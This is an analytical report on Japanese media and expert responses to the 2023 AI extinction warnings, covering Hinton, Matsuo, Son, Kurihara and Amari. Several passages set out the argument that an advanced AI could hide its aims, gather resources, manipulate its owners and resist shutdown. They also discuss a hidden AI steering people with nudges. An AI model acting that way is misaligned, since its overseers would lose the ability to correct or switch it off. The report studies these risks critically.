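# How Japanese media and the public have responded to warnings of human extinction from AI since 2023

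## What were the warnings, and how did Japan talk about AI before them?

In 2023 many of the best-known scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of several AI companies warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Most of them worked in North America or Britain and wrote in English. People in Japan already talked about machines cleverer than humans as the "2045 problem" (2045年問題). Japanese writers and broadcasters spread this phrase in the 2010s, mostly when they discussed jobs, longer lives and Japan's standing against the United States. Japanese journalists and readers could therefore fit the warnings into a story they already knew.

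### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop. The letter called for a "verifiable" halt but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the organisers sought no ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

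The signers' fears ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and a loss of control over civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction". Elon Musk and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Bengio's own institute. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures. The organisers offered translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not Japanese.

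The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, then published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report of the same day, put the number of signers above 350. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed, nor had any other Meta leader. The first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include professors in Beijing, a Russian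 researcher and Taiwan's Audrey Tang, but nobody from a Japanese institution.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The organisers wanted signatures from people who agreed that the danger was grave but disagreed about nearly everything else, including what to do. So the extinction statement makes no precise demand, unlike the pause letter, which did not mention extinction. It also gives no date, estimate of probability or account of how extinction would happen. This made it easy to sign, but newspapers that reported it, in Japan or elsewhere, had to supply the reasoning themselves or leave it out.

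Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, gave a version of the usual argument for these warnings in *Human Compatible* (2019), which the pause letter cites. The argument is roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its aims line by line, and afterwards they cannot reliably tell what it has learned to pursue. If its aim differs somewhat from what people want and the system is weak, its owners notice and switch it off. The difference matters much more if the system plans better than any human being, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown. Such a system would have reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown, and it might be able to hide both efforts until nobody could stop it. It could kill people without malice, simply by taking what they need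 to live. Sceptics in 2023 answered that AI was far too immature for this, and that its biased and false answers deserved attention first.

### The 2045 problem

The year 2045 comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a "singularity" would arrive then. Kurzweil used the term for the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The publishing arm of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, released a Japanese translation in 2007 under a title meaning "The Birth of the Post-Human".

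Kurzweil calculated the date by assuming that computing would keep improving exponentially for decades. Tsukamoto (塚本, 2015) quoted his estimates in *編集にあたって*, the editor's introduction to a special issue of a Japanese computing journal. Kurzweil estimated that by the middle of the 2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. The machine intelligence produced in a single year, at a cost of about 10<sup>12</sup> dollars, would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. That sum would buy a billion thousand-dollar computers, so each one would match the whole of present humanity. Tsukamoto thought most people had imagined clever machines since childhood but had missed the next step, in which the machines take over scientific research and speed it up.

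Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist and professor emeritus at Kobe University, gave the prediction its Japanese name, the "2045 problem". Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, credits his 2012 paperback *The 2045 Problem* with making the phrase popular. The phrase has the same form as the Japanese for the "year 2000 problem", the computer bug that many people feared. Hiroguchi (広口) compared the two in *シンギュラリティとは*, an essay for a network security association, writing that the year 2000 had passed with little trouble but 2045 would be on another scale. A "year problem" sounds like something with a deadline that a well-run country prepares for.

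The idea of the singularity spread quickly in Japan once television and the ministries picked it up. In October 2014 Tsukamoto wrote that it was fairly familiar in the West but little known in Japan. In January 2015 NHK broadcast *NEXT WORLD*, a five-part documentary on life around 2045, and in February the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up a study group on the subject. That September the Japanese edition of the magazine WIRED held a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo with the economy ministry's official support, and over 600 people came. Dentsu-ho remarked that autumn that two years earlier few people would have reacted to the number 2045. NHK returned to AI in May 2016, after a Google program had beaten champions of the board game go. In the new programme, *Angel or Devil?*, Yoshiharu Habu, the champion of shogi (Japanese chess), travelled abroad to meet the people who build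 such systems (The Japan Times, 2016).

The most immediate worry was job losses. In *2045年問題*, a conference paper with the same title as the book, Matsuda (2014) expected driverless vehicles to put lorry and taxi drivers out of work and the next wave of automation to reach ordinary office staff. Matsuda cited a forecast that half of existing jobs would be gone by the 2030s, and doubted that people who lost them could learn new trades in time. RIETI, a government-backed economic research institute, traced much of the media excitement to a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University on which occupations machines could take over. The officials were calmer. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Report 2015* (2015), the study group judged that by 2045 AI might surpass people in some respects but would not equal them overall. It named a wide income gap as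 a possible long-term problem, and expected AI to settle into households as "talented butlers, or family members".

The other major theme was merging with machines, and the tone was often hopeful. Kurzweil predicted that people would escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a public discussion that appears in Dentsu-ho's *Technology and Expression* (2016), the makers of *NEXT WORLD* recalled a survey on the programme's website. Respondents liked the idea of a rejuvenation drug most and the idea of reviving the dead on a computer least. Viewers also disliked the idea of an AI making decisions about their lives.

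Matsuda also feared for Japan. At the Tokyo summit, Matsuda put American, European and Japanese spending on AI research in the ratio 100:10:1 and concluded that "Japan's defeat is certain" unless something changed. The conference paper suggested that Japan might need an AI with a "Japanese spirit" (*Yamato-damashii*), because an AI educated by Westerners or Chinese would hold their values.

Many Japanese intellectuals dismissed the idea that AI would surpass humans. The Foreign Press Center Japan's digest of magazine debates, *AI and Humans* (2017), reports that Kuniyoshi Sakai of the University of Tokyo saw "no scientific basis" for the 2045 prediction and called the fear for jobs unwarranted. Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of information, went further in a 2018 book. According to Yamamoto's *Book Review: Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, he argued that a machine cannot truly surpass people because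 it runs on rules that somebody gave it, whereas living things change their own rules of operation in ways no outsider can predict. Nishigaki traced the dream of a superhuman mind to Christian monotheism. He saw the danger in people instead, since a rich few could secretly steer AI and pass off its output as an oracle.

### Where the two stories part

The literature on 2045 sometimes raised the possibility of human extinction. *SINGULARITYと法* (Hatano 羽田野, 2016), a law journal article, starts from the theory that AI will gain consciousness around 2045 and escape human control. Matsuda's conference paper ends with the film *The Terminator*, in which machines set out to destroy humanity, and with the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted that "godlike" machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as people would wipe out humanity.

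These are a few lines at the end of a paper about other things, though. Matsuda begins by arguing that fossil fuels and minerals will run out, and that by the end of the century industrial civilisation will either collapse into a second Stone Age or change into something higher through the singularity. Superhuman AI here looks more like the way out of catastrophe than its cause.

The most obvious difference between the 2045 problem and the 2023 extinction statement is the date. The 2045 problem has a year in its name, which in 2015 was far enough off for a thirty-year plan. The extinction statement gives no year, and some of the people who shared its concern thought dangerous systems might be only years away. The harms usually associated with the 2045 problem, such as office workers losing their jobs or a country falling behind, are also ones people can recover from, unlike extinction. But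 the remedies differ most. Matsuda wanted Japan to spend more and move faster, and the ministry's study group wanted to maximise the benefits of AI while softening its side effects. Hendrycks asked for an effort on the scale of the one that has so far prevented nuclear war, and Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had just proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A reader who took the 2023 warnings for a repeat of the 2045 problem could easily have drawn the opposite practical conclusion from the one the signers intended.

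### The Japanese words

Japanese writers usually borrow the English word "singularity" as *shingyurariti* (シンギュラリティ), though the native equivalent, *gijutsuteki tokuiten* (技術的特異点, "technological singular point"), is more common in technical prose. For superintelligence they write *chōchinō* (超知能) or the English abbreviation ASI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly the human level, is *han'yō jinkō chinō* (汎用人工知能). Matsuda (2014) defines the singularity as the moment when AI exceeds the intellectual capacity of all humanity combined, and superintelligence as AI that has done so. The article, *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威*, appeared in the same special issue that Tsukamoto introduced. Its title plays on two words pronounced *kyōi*, 驚異 ("wonder") and 脅威 ("threat").

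Japanese has two common nouns for the feared outcome. *Zetsumetsu* (絶滅) is the biological term for the extinction of a species, such as the dodo. *Metsubō* (滅亡) means ruin or downfall, and historians use it for dynasties and states as well as humanity. Both contain the character 滅, as do the everyday verbs *horobiru* (to perish) and *horobosu* (to destroy). These verbs have loose meanings. Matsuda uses *horobiru* for an industrial civilisation whose survivors go back to stone tools, and has to add "completely" to mean that everyone dies. A Japanese headline about humanity's *metsubō* may therefore mean something vaguer than "extinction" in the English statement.

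### Who carries the news

NHK, which households fund through a licence fee, reaches the whole country and did much to spread the idea of 2045. The national dailies are the Yomiuri, the Asahi, the Mainichi, the Sankei and the business paper Nikkei. *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢* (Kawashima 河島, 2021), a study of how Japanese papers have written about AI and robots, cites a 2016 ranking in which the Yomiuri and the Asahi had the two largest circulations in the world, and describes both as papers for general readers rather than an educated elite. The number of newspaper reporters in Japan fell by about a quarter, from 20,979 in 2004 to 15,434 in 2024, according to industry figures that Katsu Tsunoda, the Asahi's president, showed at a university meeting in March 2025 (角田, 2025, *AI時代のジャーナリズム*).

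The wire agencies Kyodo and Jiji supply other newsrooms, so a short item from either can appear in many regional papers and on web portals. Technology sites such as ITmedia and Gigazine follow the AI companies closely and often summarise English-language news within a day or so. The Japanese editions of WIRED, Newsweek, Forbes and other foreign magazines mix translated articles with local ones, and the translations can bring an American argument about extinction to Japanese readers almost unaltered. The older monthlies, Chūō Kōron and Bungei Shunjū, print longer essays by academics and public figures.

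Kawashima counted the articles in the Yomiuri, the Asahi and Nikkei that contained the Japanese term for artificial intelligence, *jinkō chinō*, from 1956 to mid-2020. The papers published hardly any before the 1980s, when they began covering a government project to build a new generation of computers. Interest then lapsed for about twenty years. The number of articles rose steeply from 2014, far exceeded its 1980s level, peaked in 2018 and began to fall in 2019. Some of that fall may be because journalists had started to write "AI" instead, which the search would have missed.

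## How did Japanese media report the 2023 statement and the pioneers' warnings?

The Jiji news agency carried a translated report of Geoffrey Hinton's warning, the first big one of May 2023, mostly as a story about jobs and false information. In early 2024, reporters from the business daily Nikkei interviewed Hinton at home in Canada and gave a fuller account of why AI might turn on people. It is much harder to establish how Japanese newspapers handled the extinction statement itself.

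### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023 and explained why in an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May. The French news agency AFP summarised the interview, and its Japanese service, AFPBB News, translated the summary. Jiji ran this version of Hinton's warning on 9 May, eight days after the interview was published, under the headline *「AIのゴッドファーザー」、米グーグルを去る* ("'Godfather of AI' leaves Google").

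In it Hinton warns that progress in AI brings "serious risks to society and humanity". The particular harms are these:

- Competition is pushing the big technology companies to develop AI dangerously fast.
- Chatbots may take people's jobs, and not only the drudgery.
- Fake text and images may flood the internet until ordinary people cannot tell what is true.
- Malicious people will misuse the technology, and Hinton sees no easy way to stop them.

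The list does not include extinction, and neither *zetsumetsu* nor *metsubō* appears. AFP's English text, which Jiji printed below the translation, does not mention extinction either, so no Japanese editor removed it. The German broadcaster DW's coverage was similar. In *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), the dangers mentioned near the top are loss of control and convincing hoaxes.

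However, the Japanese translation appears to omit two of Hinton's remarks from AFP's English version, that the newest systems are already "eclipsing human intelligence in some ways" and that what goes on inside them may be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain". I think this is the most important difference between the two versions, because the argument for extinction starts from machines that can outthink people. Without that step, Hinton's remaining worries are about reckless companies and dishonest users.

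The translators made a smaller change to Hinton's recommendation. He said in English that scientists should not "scale this up more" until they know whether they can control it. AI researchers use "scaling up" to mean training larger models with more data and computing power. The translators used *te o hirogeru* (手を広げる), an everyday idiom for branching out into new activities. Japanese readers would still have understood that Hinton was worried about control, but probably not what he wanted scientists to stop doing.

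In English, AFP reported only that Hinton did not sign the pause letter at the time. The Japanese translators also added the useful context that he still worked for Google then, but they left out the company's reply, in which its AI chief, Jeff Dean, thanked Hinton and promised a "responsible approach".

Kyodo, the other big Japanese agency, had already used much stronger language. Lam (2023), in *Do AI bots like ChatGPT threaten humanity if left unchecked?*, reported from Takasaki that AI had brought the world to an "existential crisis", as nuclear weapons and biotechnology had before it. Lam wrote that "some experts" thought humanity's future could be at risk without worldwide checks. The article appeared on 1 May, four weeks before the extinction statement made a very similar comparison. Because Lam wrote in English and the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN carried the piece, it is weak evidence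 that people in Japan read about the idea, though it is good evidence that a reporter at a Japanese agency took it seriously.

### The extinction statement in the Japanese press

In its press release of 30 May, the Center for AI Safety announced a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" and stressed the range of the signers, who included philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists as well as computer scientists. The technology site Gigazine was among the Japanese outlets that covered the statement.

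Too few Japanese reports from those days have surfaced to fairly compare their headlines, their length or the word they used for extinction, or to tell whether reporters called Japanese experts or gave space to doubters such as Yann LeCun of Meta. The gap is worst for NHK and the national dailies, which matter most for what the general public heard. It is therefore unclear whether the statement was front-page news in Japan or got only a few lines from a news agency.

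There is better evidence of what else the press was writing about AI that spring and summer. On 17 May, between Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, Nihon Shinbun Kyokai (2023), the association of Japanese newspaper publishers, issued a statement on generative AI, which produces text and images. Part of it criticised how an earlier amendment to Japan's copyright law had been passed. By the association's account, legislators had mainly wanted to encourage Japanese search engines and had hardly mentioned AI. The association said copyright owners did not object because nobody had told them that AI could produce new works and threaten them, so the amendment passed without much debate. The publishers now feared that AI companies would use their articles and photographs without permission. Their complaint was about a present commercial injury, and the same companies would decide two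 weeks later how much space to give the extinction statement.

The English-language Japan Times keeps a running list of its articles about ChatGPT. In the week or so after Hinton's resignation, the list included pieces on a plagiarism-detection program, AI in Japanese fashion, and chatbots in courtrooms, along with a commentary on the "promise and peril" of generative AI. About a month after the extinction statement, headlines on the list concerned Japan's preference for softer AI rules, students who used ChatGPT to apply for jobs, and "the myth of AI-driven unemployment". The list shows that extinction had to compete with a lot of other AI news, but not that the paper ignored the subject, since the editors may well have filed articles about it under another heading.

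Japanese reporters did original work on why AI systems behave as they do, a question close to the extinction argument. On 21 June the Yomiuri covered LLM-jp, a new group of leading Japanese researchers who planned to study the principles of generative AI, according to a notice from the group. On 5 September the Asahi published an article on Japanese-built language models. Its headline, in LLM-jp's English version, refers to the secret of a "cleverness" that "cannot be explained". Hinton and others feared these systems partly because nobody could explain them. In the two headlines, this ignorance appears as a scientific puzzle and a reason to build models in Japan, though the articles themselves may have discussed the dangers too.

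Journalists in Japan discussed reporting and readers' judgement in the age of generative AI at an online panel on 30 October 2023. The Foreign Press Center Japan held the panel with support from Nikkei and the foreign ministry. Akira Ikegami moderated, and the panelists included Japanese correspondents for Western media. In its introduction, the center described AI and robots as already indispensable because Japan has too few workers and an ageing population.

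### Nikkei's interview with Hinton

Nikkei's reporters asked Hinton directly about the larger danger. In their introduction to the English version of the interview, they ask how the world will change "when" it enters an age in which AI has surpassed human intelligence in all fields, so they evidently saw little need to argue over whether this would happen. Hinton told Nikkei that he had spoken to his boss at Google both about retiring, because he was 75, and about "the existential threat of AI". He also wanted to be free to discuss the threat in public. Jiji had reported that Hinton left to warn about danger, and Nikkei's interview made clear that he meant a danger to human existence.

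*"The Godfather of AI" Hinton*, a short summary on the website of the scientific publisher PeerJ, includes a link that dates Nikkei's Chinese edition of the interview to 22 March 2024. The summary is second-hand, so its wording may not match Hinton's exactly, but it attributes to him an explanation of how things could go wrong.

A very capable AI given a large goal, such as stopping climate change, might find that human beings are the cause of the problem. Harming people, or taking power away from them, would then be one way to achieve the goal, even though nobody had asked it to harm anyone. Its owners would presumably try to switch it off, but Hinton said that AI systems will grow more sophisticated as they compete with one another and could learn to manipulate people to avoid being disabled. An AI that can persuade its owners not to shut it down does not need a body or a weapon. This argument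 is close to Stuart Russell's and includes the steps missing from the Jiji report.

Hinton also speculated that weapons able to find and kill people on their own could arrive within ten years. He expected countries to restrict them only after something terrible happened, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. This danger is separate from the one in the climate example, where a system does something nobody wanted, because an autonomous weapon can kill a great many people while doing exactly what its owner wants.

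Hinton apparently went even further, claiming that AI already has experiences similar to human cognition and awareness. Sumability's *AI Pioneer Hinton Discusses AI's Rapid Progress and Potential Impact on Humanity* (2024), an automatic digest of the English version dated 31 March, lists this among his beliefs. Toru Nishigaki had told Japanese readers almost the opposite in his 2018 book.

The interview shows that at least one major Japanese paper considered the existential threat worth a trip to Canada and publication in several languages. It does not show how readers responded or whether other papers followed. Nikkei's core readers are businesspeople, who are not typical of the Japanese public.

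### The Nobel Prize, and two missing voices

Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. In a telephone interview just afterwards (Nobel Prize, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he said he hoped the award might make people take his fears more seriously, and that safety research was urgently needed. One might expect the award to have that effect in Japan too, since journalists would find it hard to dismiss a new Nobel laureate.

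No known study compares Japanese coverage before and after Hinton's Nobel Prize, so there is no good evidence on whether the prize changed it. Takamatsu (2025), *The Nobel Prize and a new era of AI research*, a two-page note in a Japanese geography journal, celebrates AI's contributions to medicine, climate science and education. In the abstract, Takamatsu asks researchers to address ethical problems so that everyone shares fairly in the benefits, and does not mention extinction. An academic note is a poor guide to newspaper coverage, but this one suggests why the prize might have had less effect than Hinton hoped. The committee had honoured his research, which people could admire without thinking about his warnings.

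Most of the evidence found so far of the pioneers' warnings in Japanese news concerns Hinton. No interview that Yoshua Bengio gave to a Japanese outlet before 2026 has surfaced, and neither has a Japanese report from those years that contrasts LeCun's dissent with Hinton's and Bengio's views. Either may exist in a newspaper archive.

### Translation, original reporting and the missing counts

Language was only one reason for relying on translated copy, since Japanese newspapers could reach Hinton when they wanted to. The Yomiuri had interviewed him exclusively at a Tokyo hotel on 18 November 2019, and DW used a photograph from that interview when it reported his resignation. Jiji's use of AFP looks more like ordinary agency practice for a story that had broken in New York. The items from 2023 suggest that the warning itself came from abroad while Japanese reporters did their own work on Japanese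 research, rules and jobs, although Nikkei's interview does not fit that pattern. This is a guess based on very few articles.

A proper measurement would require counting how many articles in a large Japanese sample mention extinction, and no such study has turned up. Kawashima's count of newspaper articles, described above, stops in mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. *生成系AIに対する社会的関心の日中韓比較*, a later study by 白土 and 華, compares Japan, China and South Korea using topic models, software that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. It analyses what social media users posted about ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure press coverage.

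There is more international research, but it does little to fill the gap. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) covers 24,827 articles from 2018 to 2023. Much of the earlier work it reviews is about American newspapers. One of those studies, of five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018, found that journalists wrote about AI's benefits more often than its risks but were more specific about the risks. Another found that ordinary citizens' views were notably absent. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that studies of AI in the news have mostly examined the general discussion, its themes and its tone, and have paid little attention to risks specifically.

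The American findings may not hold for Japan. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) measured the share of articles that mentioned each broad type of AI risk in a sample of news from several countries. The shares differed between countries by more than chance would explain for every type except privacy and security. Nobody seems to have published the share of Japanese articles about AI that mention extinction.

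## How did Japanese researchers and business leaders answer?

The leading Japanese figures who discussed advanced AI after 2023 disagreed about how dangerous it was, but most assumed that Japan could not stop it. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's panel of AI experts, wanted Japan to catch up. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank, wanted to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Satoshi Kurihara and the neural-network pioneer Shun'ichi Amari thought that today's AI has no purpose or mind of its own, though both worried about what might come next. Hiroshi Yamakawa took the extinction warning most seriously and looked for conditions under which people could live alongside machines they no longer controlled.

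### Matsuo and the danger of falling behind

Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, took part in the Japan Economic Foundation's April 2024 roundtable, *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* The moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, mentioned the view that AI was a "devilish invention" comparable to the nuclear bomb and asked what the singularity would mean for humanity and for Japan. Matsuo said it was not necessarily a good idea to start there, because the discussion would become "somewhat divergent". He preferred to discuss the many ways industry could already use AI to raise productivity. When Toyoda turned to the dangers, Matsuo named problems that engineers can work on now, such as finding out what data a model has learned from and preventing dangerous or discriminatory output.

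Matsuo put the subject aside without saying how likely extinction was, and he expected several more major breakthroughs. He also knew who was making the argument. In *人工知能と倫理* (2016), an article on AI and ethics, Matsuo, Toyoaki Nishida and colleagues had listed the Future of Life Institute and the group founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone.

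Matsuo's more pressing worry was that Japan was "completely behind" in digital technology. He recommended "the strategy of the loser", which is to keep making the best available moves and wait for an opening. A reasonable argument for putting this first is that if Japanese companies do not build the most powerful models, a cautious Japan gives up the benefits of AI without making anyone else's models safer. But Matsuo also said that Japan was well placed to influence international rule-making, between a strict European Union and an American government focused on innovation. Japan could use that influence to press for checks on dangerous systems even if it does not build them.

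The other two guests were more openly sceptical of fears about AI. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, accepted that there was "a risk of a technological singularity in the future" but thought that not using AI was also a risk for companies short of workers. She said people tend to overestimate the risk of things they do not understand. Chizuru Suga of the economy ministry recalled that experts had once expected printing to corrupt human memory. The comparison is reassuring about AI as a tool, but the extinction argument is about machines that, unlike a printing press, pursue goals.

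Murakami personally favored guidelines that officials could update quickly, rather than a law. Haruki Ueno (2026), an emeritus professor at the National Institute of Informatics, called for compulsory ethical standards for developers and for international cooperation to avoid catastrophe.

An unnamed member of a government working group came closest to saying that the danger is far off. According to Cabinet Office (内閣府) papers on AI investment, this person said that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that the extreme pace of recent improvement would not continue. The member concluded that Japan should spend its money on putting AI into robots and particular industries rather than on a head-on race with richer countries.

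Matsuo was still chairing the government's expert panel on 9 April 2026, according to the minutes of its fourth meeting (2026). Later that month he told a Tokyo technology fair that human-level AI would arrive "sooner or later" and that people should use it to benefit society. Asia News Network's *SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026) also reports that his laboratory had produced 42 start-ups and that he hoped for 100 a year. He was more direct about human-level AI than at the roundtable, but his priorities had hardly changed.

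### Son and superintelligence as a business goal

Matsuo has also been an outside director of SoftBank Group since 2019, according to the biography in his slides *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025). Son, the group's chief executive, willingly takes the singularity as his starting point. Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* that Son predicted in February 2017 that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades, which meant by 2047, close to Kurzweil's date.

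By October 2023 Son had shortened his forecast for the arrival of AGI to within ten years. He told SoftBank's corporate conference that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all human beings put together, according to Reuters' *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years* (2023). At the company's annual meeting on 21 June 2024, he turned to superintelligence, forecasting AI "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, AI News (2024) reported. He now described AGI as something like a human genius, up to ten times as capable as an average person.

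These multiples are hard to reconcile. In 2023 Son described AGI as ten times smarter than all eight billion people combined, but in 2024 he described it as ten times smarter than one average person. If "smarter than humans" refers to individual humans, even the superintelligence he predicted for 2035 would fall far short of what he had promised for 2033. Nobody has a scale for adding up intelligence in this way, so the figures are better evidence of Son's ambition than of what AI will be able to do.

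"This is what I was born to do, to realize ASI," Son said in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* (2025), he hoped that in ten years the company would be "the world's No.1 ASI platform provider". The message's notes record a 7.5-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement.

Taylor (2023) pointed out in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* that Son was looking forward to the same kind of AI that had prompted the doomsday warnings. Son compared people who fail to adopt AI to goldfish. He meant this as advice to adopt it, but the comparison supports the warnings at least as well, because a goldfish depends entirely on its owner's goodwill, and enthusiasm for AI would not make people in that position any safer.

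Son agrees with the signers of the extinction statement that machines can become far cleverer than people, a claim many Japanese intellectuals reject. Stuart Russell's argument starts from that claim. To answer Russell, Son would need a reason to expect that a machine 10,000 times as clever as a person would stay under control or wish people well, and his forecast does not include one.

Son was no more cautious in 2026. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) reported that he told shareholders on 24 June that it was "blasphemy against AI" to call it a bubble. He was answering people who were worried about their money rather than about humanity. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported that Son aimed to increase the group's net assets 14-fold in 16 years, to 1,000 trillion yen, which would take growth of about 18% a year.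 He also planned to stay for another ten to fifteen years and to make SoftBank the world's leading robot company. Three weeks after the shareholder meeting, he told business customers that he expected 20% of GDP to be related to AI in fifteen years, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026).

### Kurihara and Amari on purpose and mind

Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, starts from a view close to Toru Nishigaki's, that machines only follow rules they are given, but he also considers what an autonomous AI would be like. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* (Kurihara 栗原, 2024), an essay on living with AI, he compares ChatGPT to a pocket knife that has blades for many tasks but needs a person to choose between them. An autonomous AI would be a knife that understood the situation and chose the blade itself. It would need a purpose, as living things have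 the purpose of staying alive. Its designers would give it a broad goal, such as keeping the house clean, and it would work out the smaller goals on its own.

This distinction is a good answer to the extinction warning as long as AI remains a tool, but Kurihara does not think it will. He writes that AI's seventy years as a tool are ending, that autonomous AI should arrive before long, and that developers are already turning language models into agents. He warns that people could lose control completely if an AI became able to rewrite its own purpose. Russell's argument implies that this could happen even without such a rewrite, because a system that sets its own subgoals could make avoiding a shutdown one of them.

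Kurihara nevertheless hopes that AI could protect humanity. He thinks that war, global heating and false information are endangering humanity, and he doubts that people can save themselves. Measures that protect society as a whole often hurt some individuals, and politicians, who are individuals too, find them hard to adopt. An autonomous AI could propose such measures without hesitation. People would learn to trust its judgement on easy problems first, then on harder ones. Eventually it might watch over humanity like the Buddha in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who lets the Monkey King fly to the end of the world without leaving his palm. In Kurihara's version, the AI would never reveal itself and would steer people with small nudges.

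The problem is that people would come to trust it through good results on easy problems, which only show that an AI behaves well while its owners can still check and correct it. A manipulative system of the kind Hinton described to Nikkei could have an excellent record until its owners could no longer correct it. A hidden guardian would be worse, since people can hardly switch off something they do not know exists.

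Kurihara signed the essay as president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, but it sets out his own views rather than the society's. Matsuo and colleagues noted that the society had set up an ethics committee in 2014, long before the warnings of 2023.

Kurihara's emphasis seems to have shifted. In the abstract of *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生*, an article on the "AI threat" debate from before ChatGPT, he named biased data, lost jobs, digital copies of dead people and autonomous weapons, but not loss of control. His 2024 essay mentions loss of control briefly. In *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (2025), slides for a talk that also dealt with autonomous weapons, he returned to the pressure of competition. He argued that Japan should basically use AI for perception and judgement, because it outperforms people at both and other countries will use it anyway. He asked whether Japan could change only when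 "black ships" came, a reference to the American warships that forced it to open its ports in the 1850s.

Amari is in some ways Japan's counterpart to Hinton. In *AIの歴史と発展 これからの社会と文明* (Amari 甘利, 2025), he recalls that in 1967 he published a way to train neural networks with several layers, nearly twenty years before Hinton and colleagues presented the same idea. But he disagrees with Hinton's apparent belief that AI is already aware. Amari thinks consciousness arose because people who work together need to tell one another what they intend, and so have to know it themselves. In his view, AI will not acquire a mind automatically, though people might be able to implant one. A robot could predict its owner's feelings and act glad or sad in response, but it would be calculating coldly and pretending, and Amari thinks a robot is better off that way.

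Amari was not addressing the extinction argument here, and his point does little to weaken it. The argument requires a system that plans well towards a goal, but the system need not feel anything. Hinton fears something close to a machine that calculates without emotion and imitates sympathy well enough to win people over.

Amari still worries about AI. He writes that nobody can stop its momentum, that armies already use it to kill, and that it could widen the gap between rich and poor without limit. He also dislikes the comfortable future in which machines do most of the work and people live on a basic income, which he calls humanity's "self-domestication". He warns that humans could destroy their own civilisation. Many have perished before, he says, and "we must not destroy" (*horobosu*) this one.

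He went slightly further in his slides *AIの歴史、現状、未来文明の展望* (2026), for an Engineering Academy of Japan event in April 2026. After the words "technology will not stop", he asked whether we can control it. Under the heading "collapse of civilisation" he listed military use, the struggle for dominance, the decline of human thinking, populism and "AI with a mind". In 2025 he had mentioned AI with an implanted mind as a possibility but had not counted it among the dangers. The change suggests he has become more concerned, though one line on a slide is weak evidence.

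### Yamakawa and living with superintelligence

Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, wanted to build AGI when he took up the problem. In 2015 he co-founded the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, and in *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a Future of Life Institute interview, he discussed how to make AGI benefit the whole world. He now also directs the AI Alignment Network. "Alignment" usually means work on making an AI's aims match those of people.

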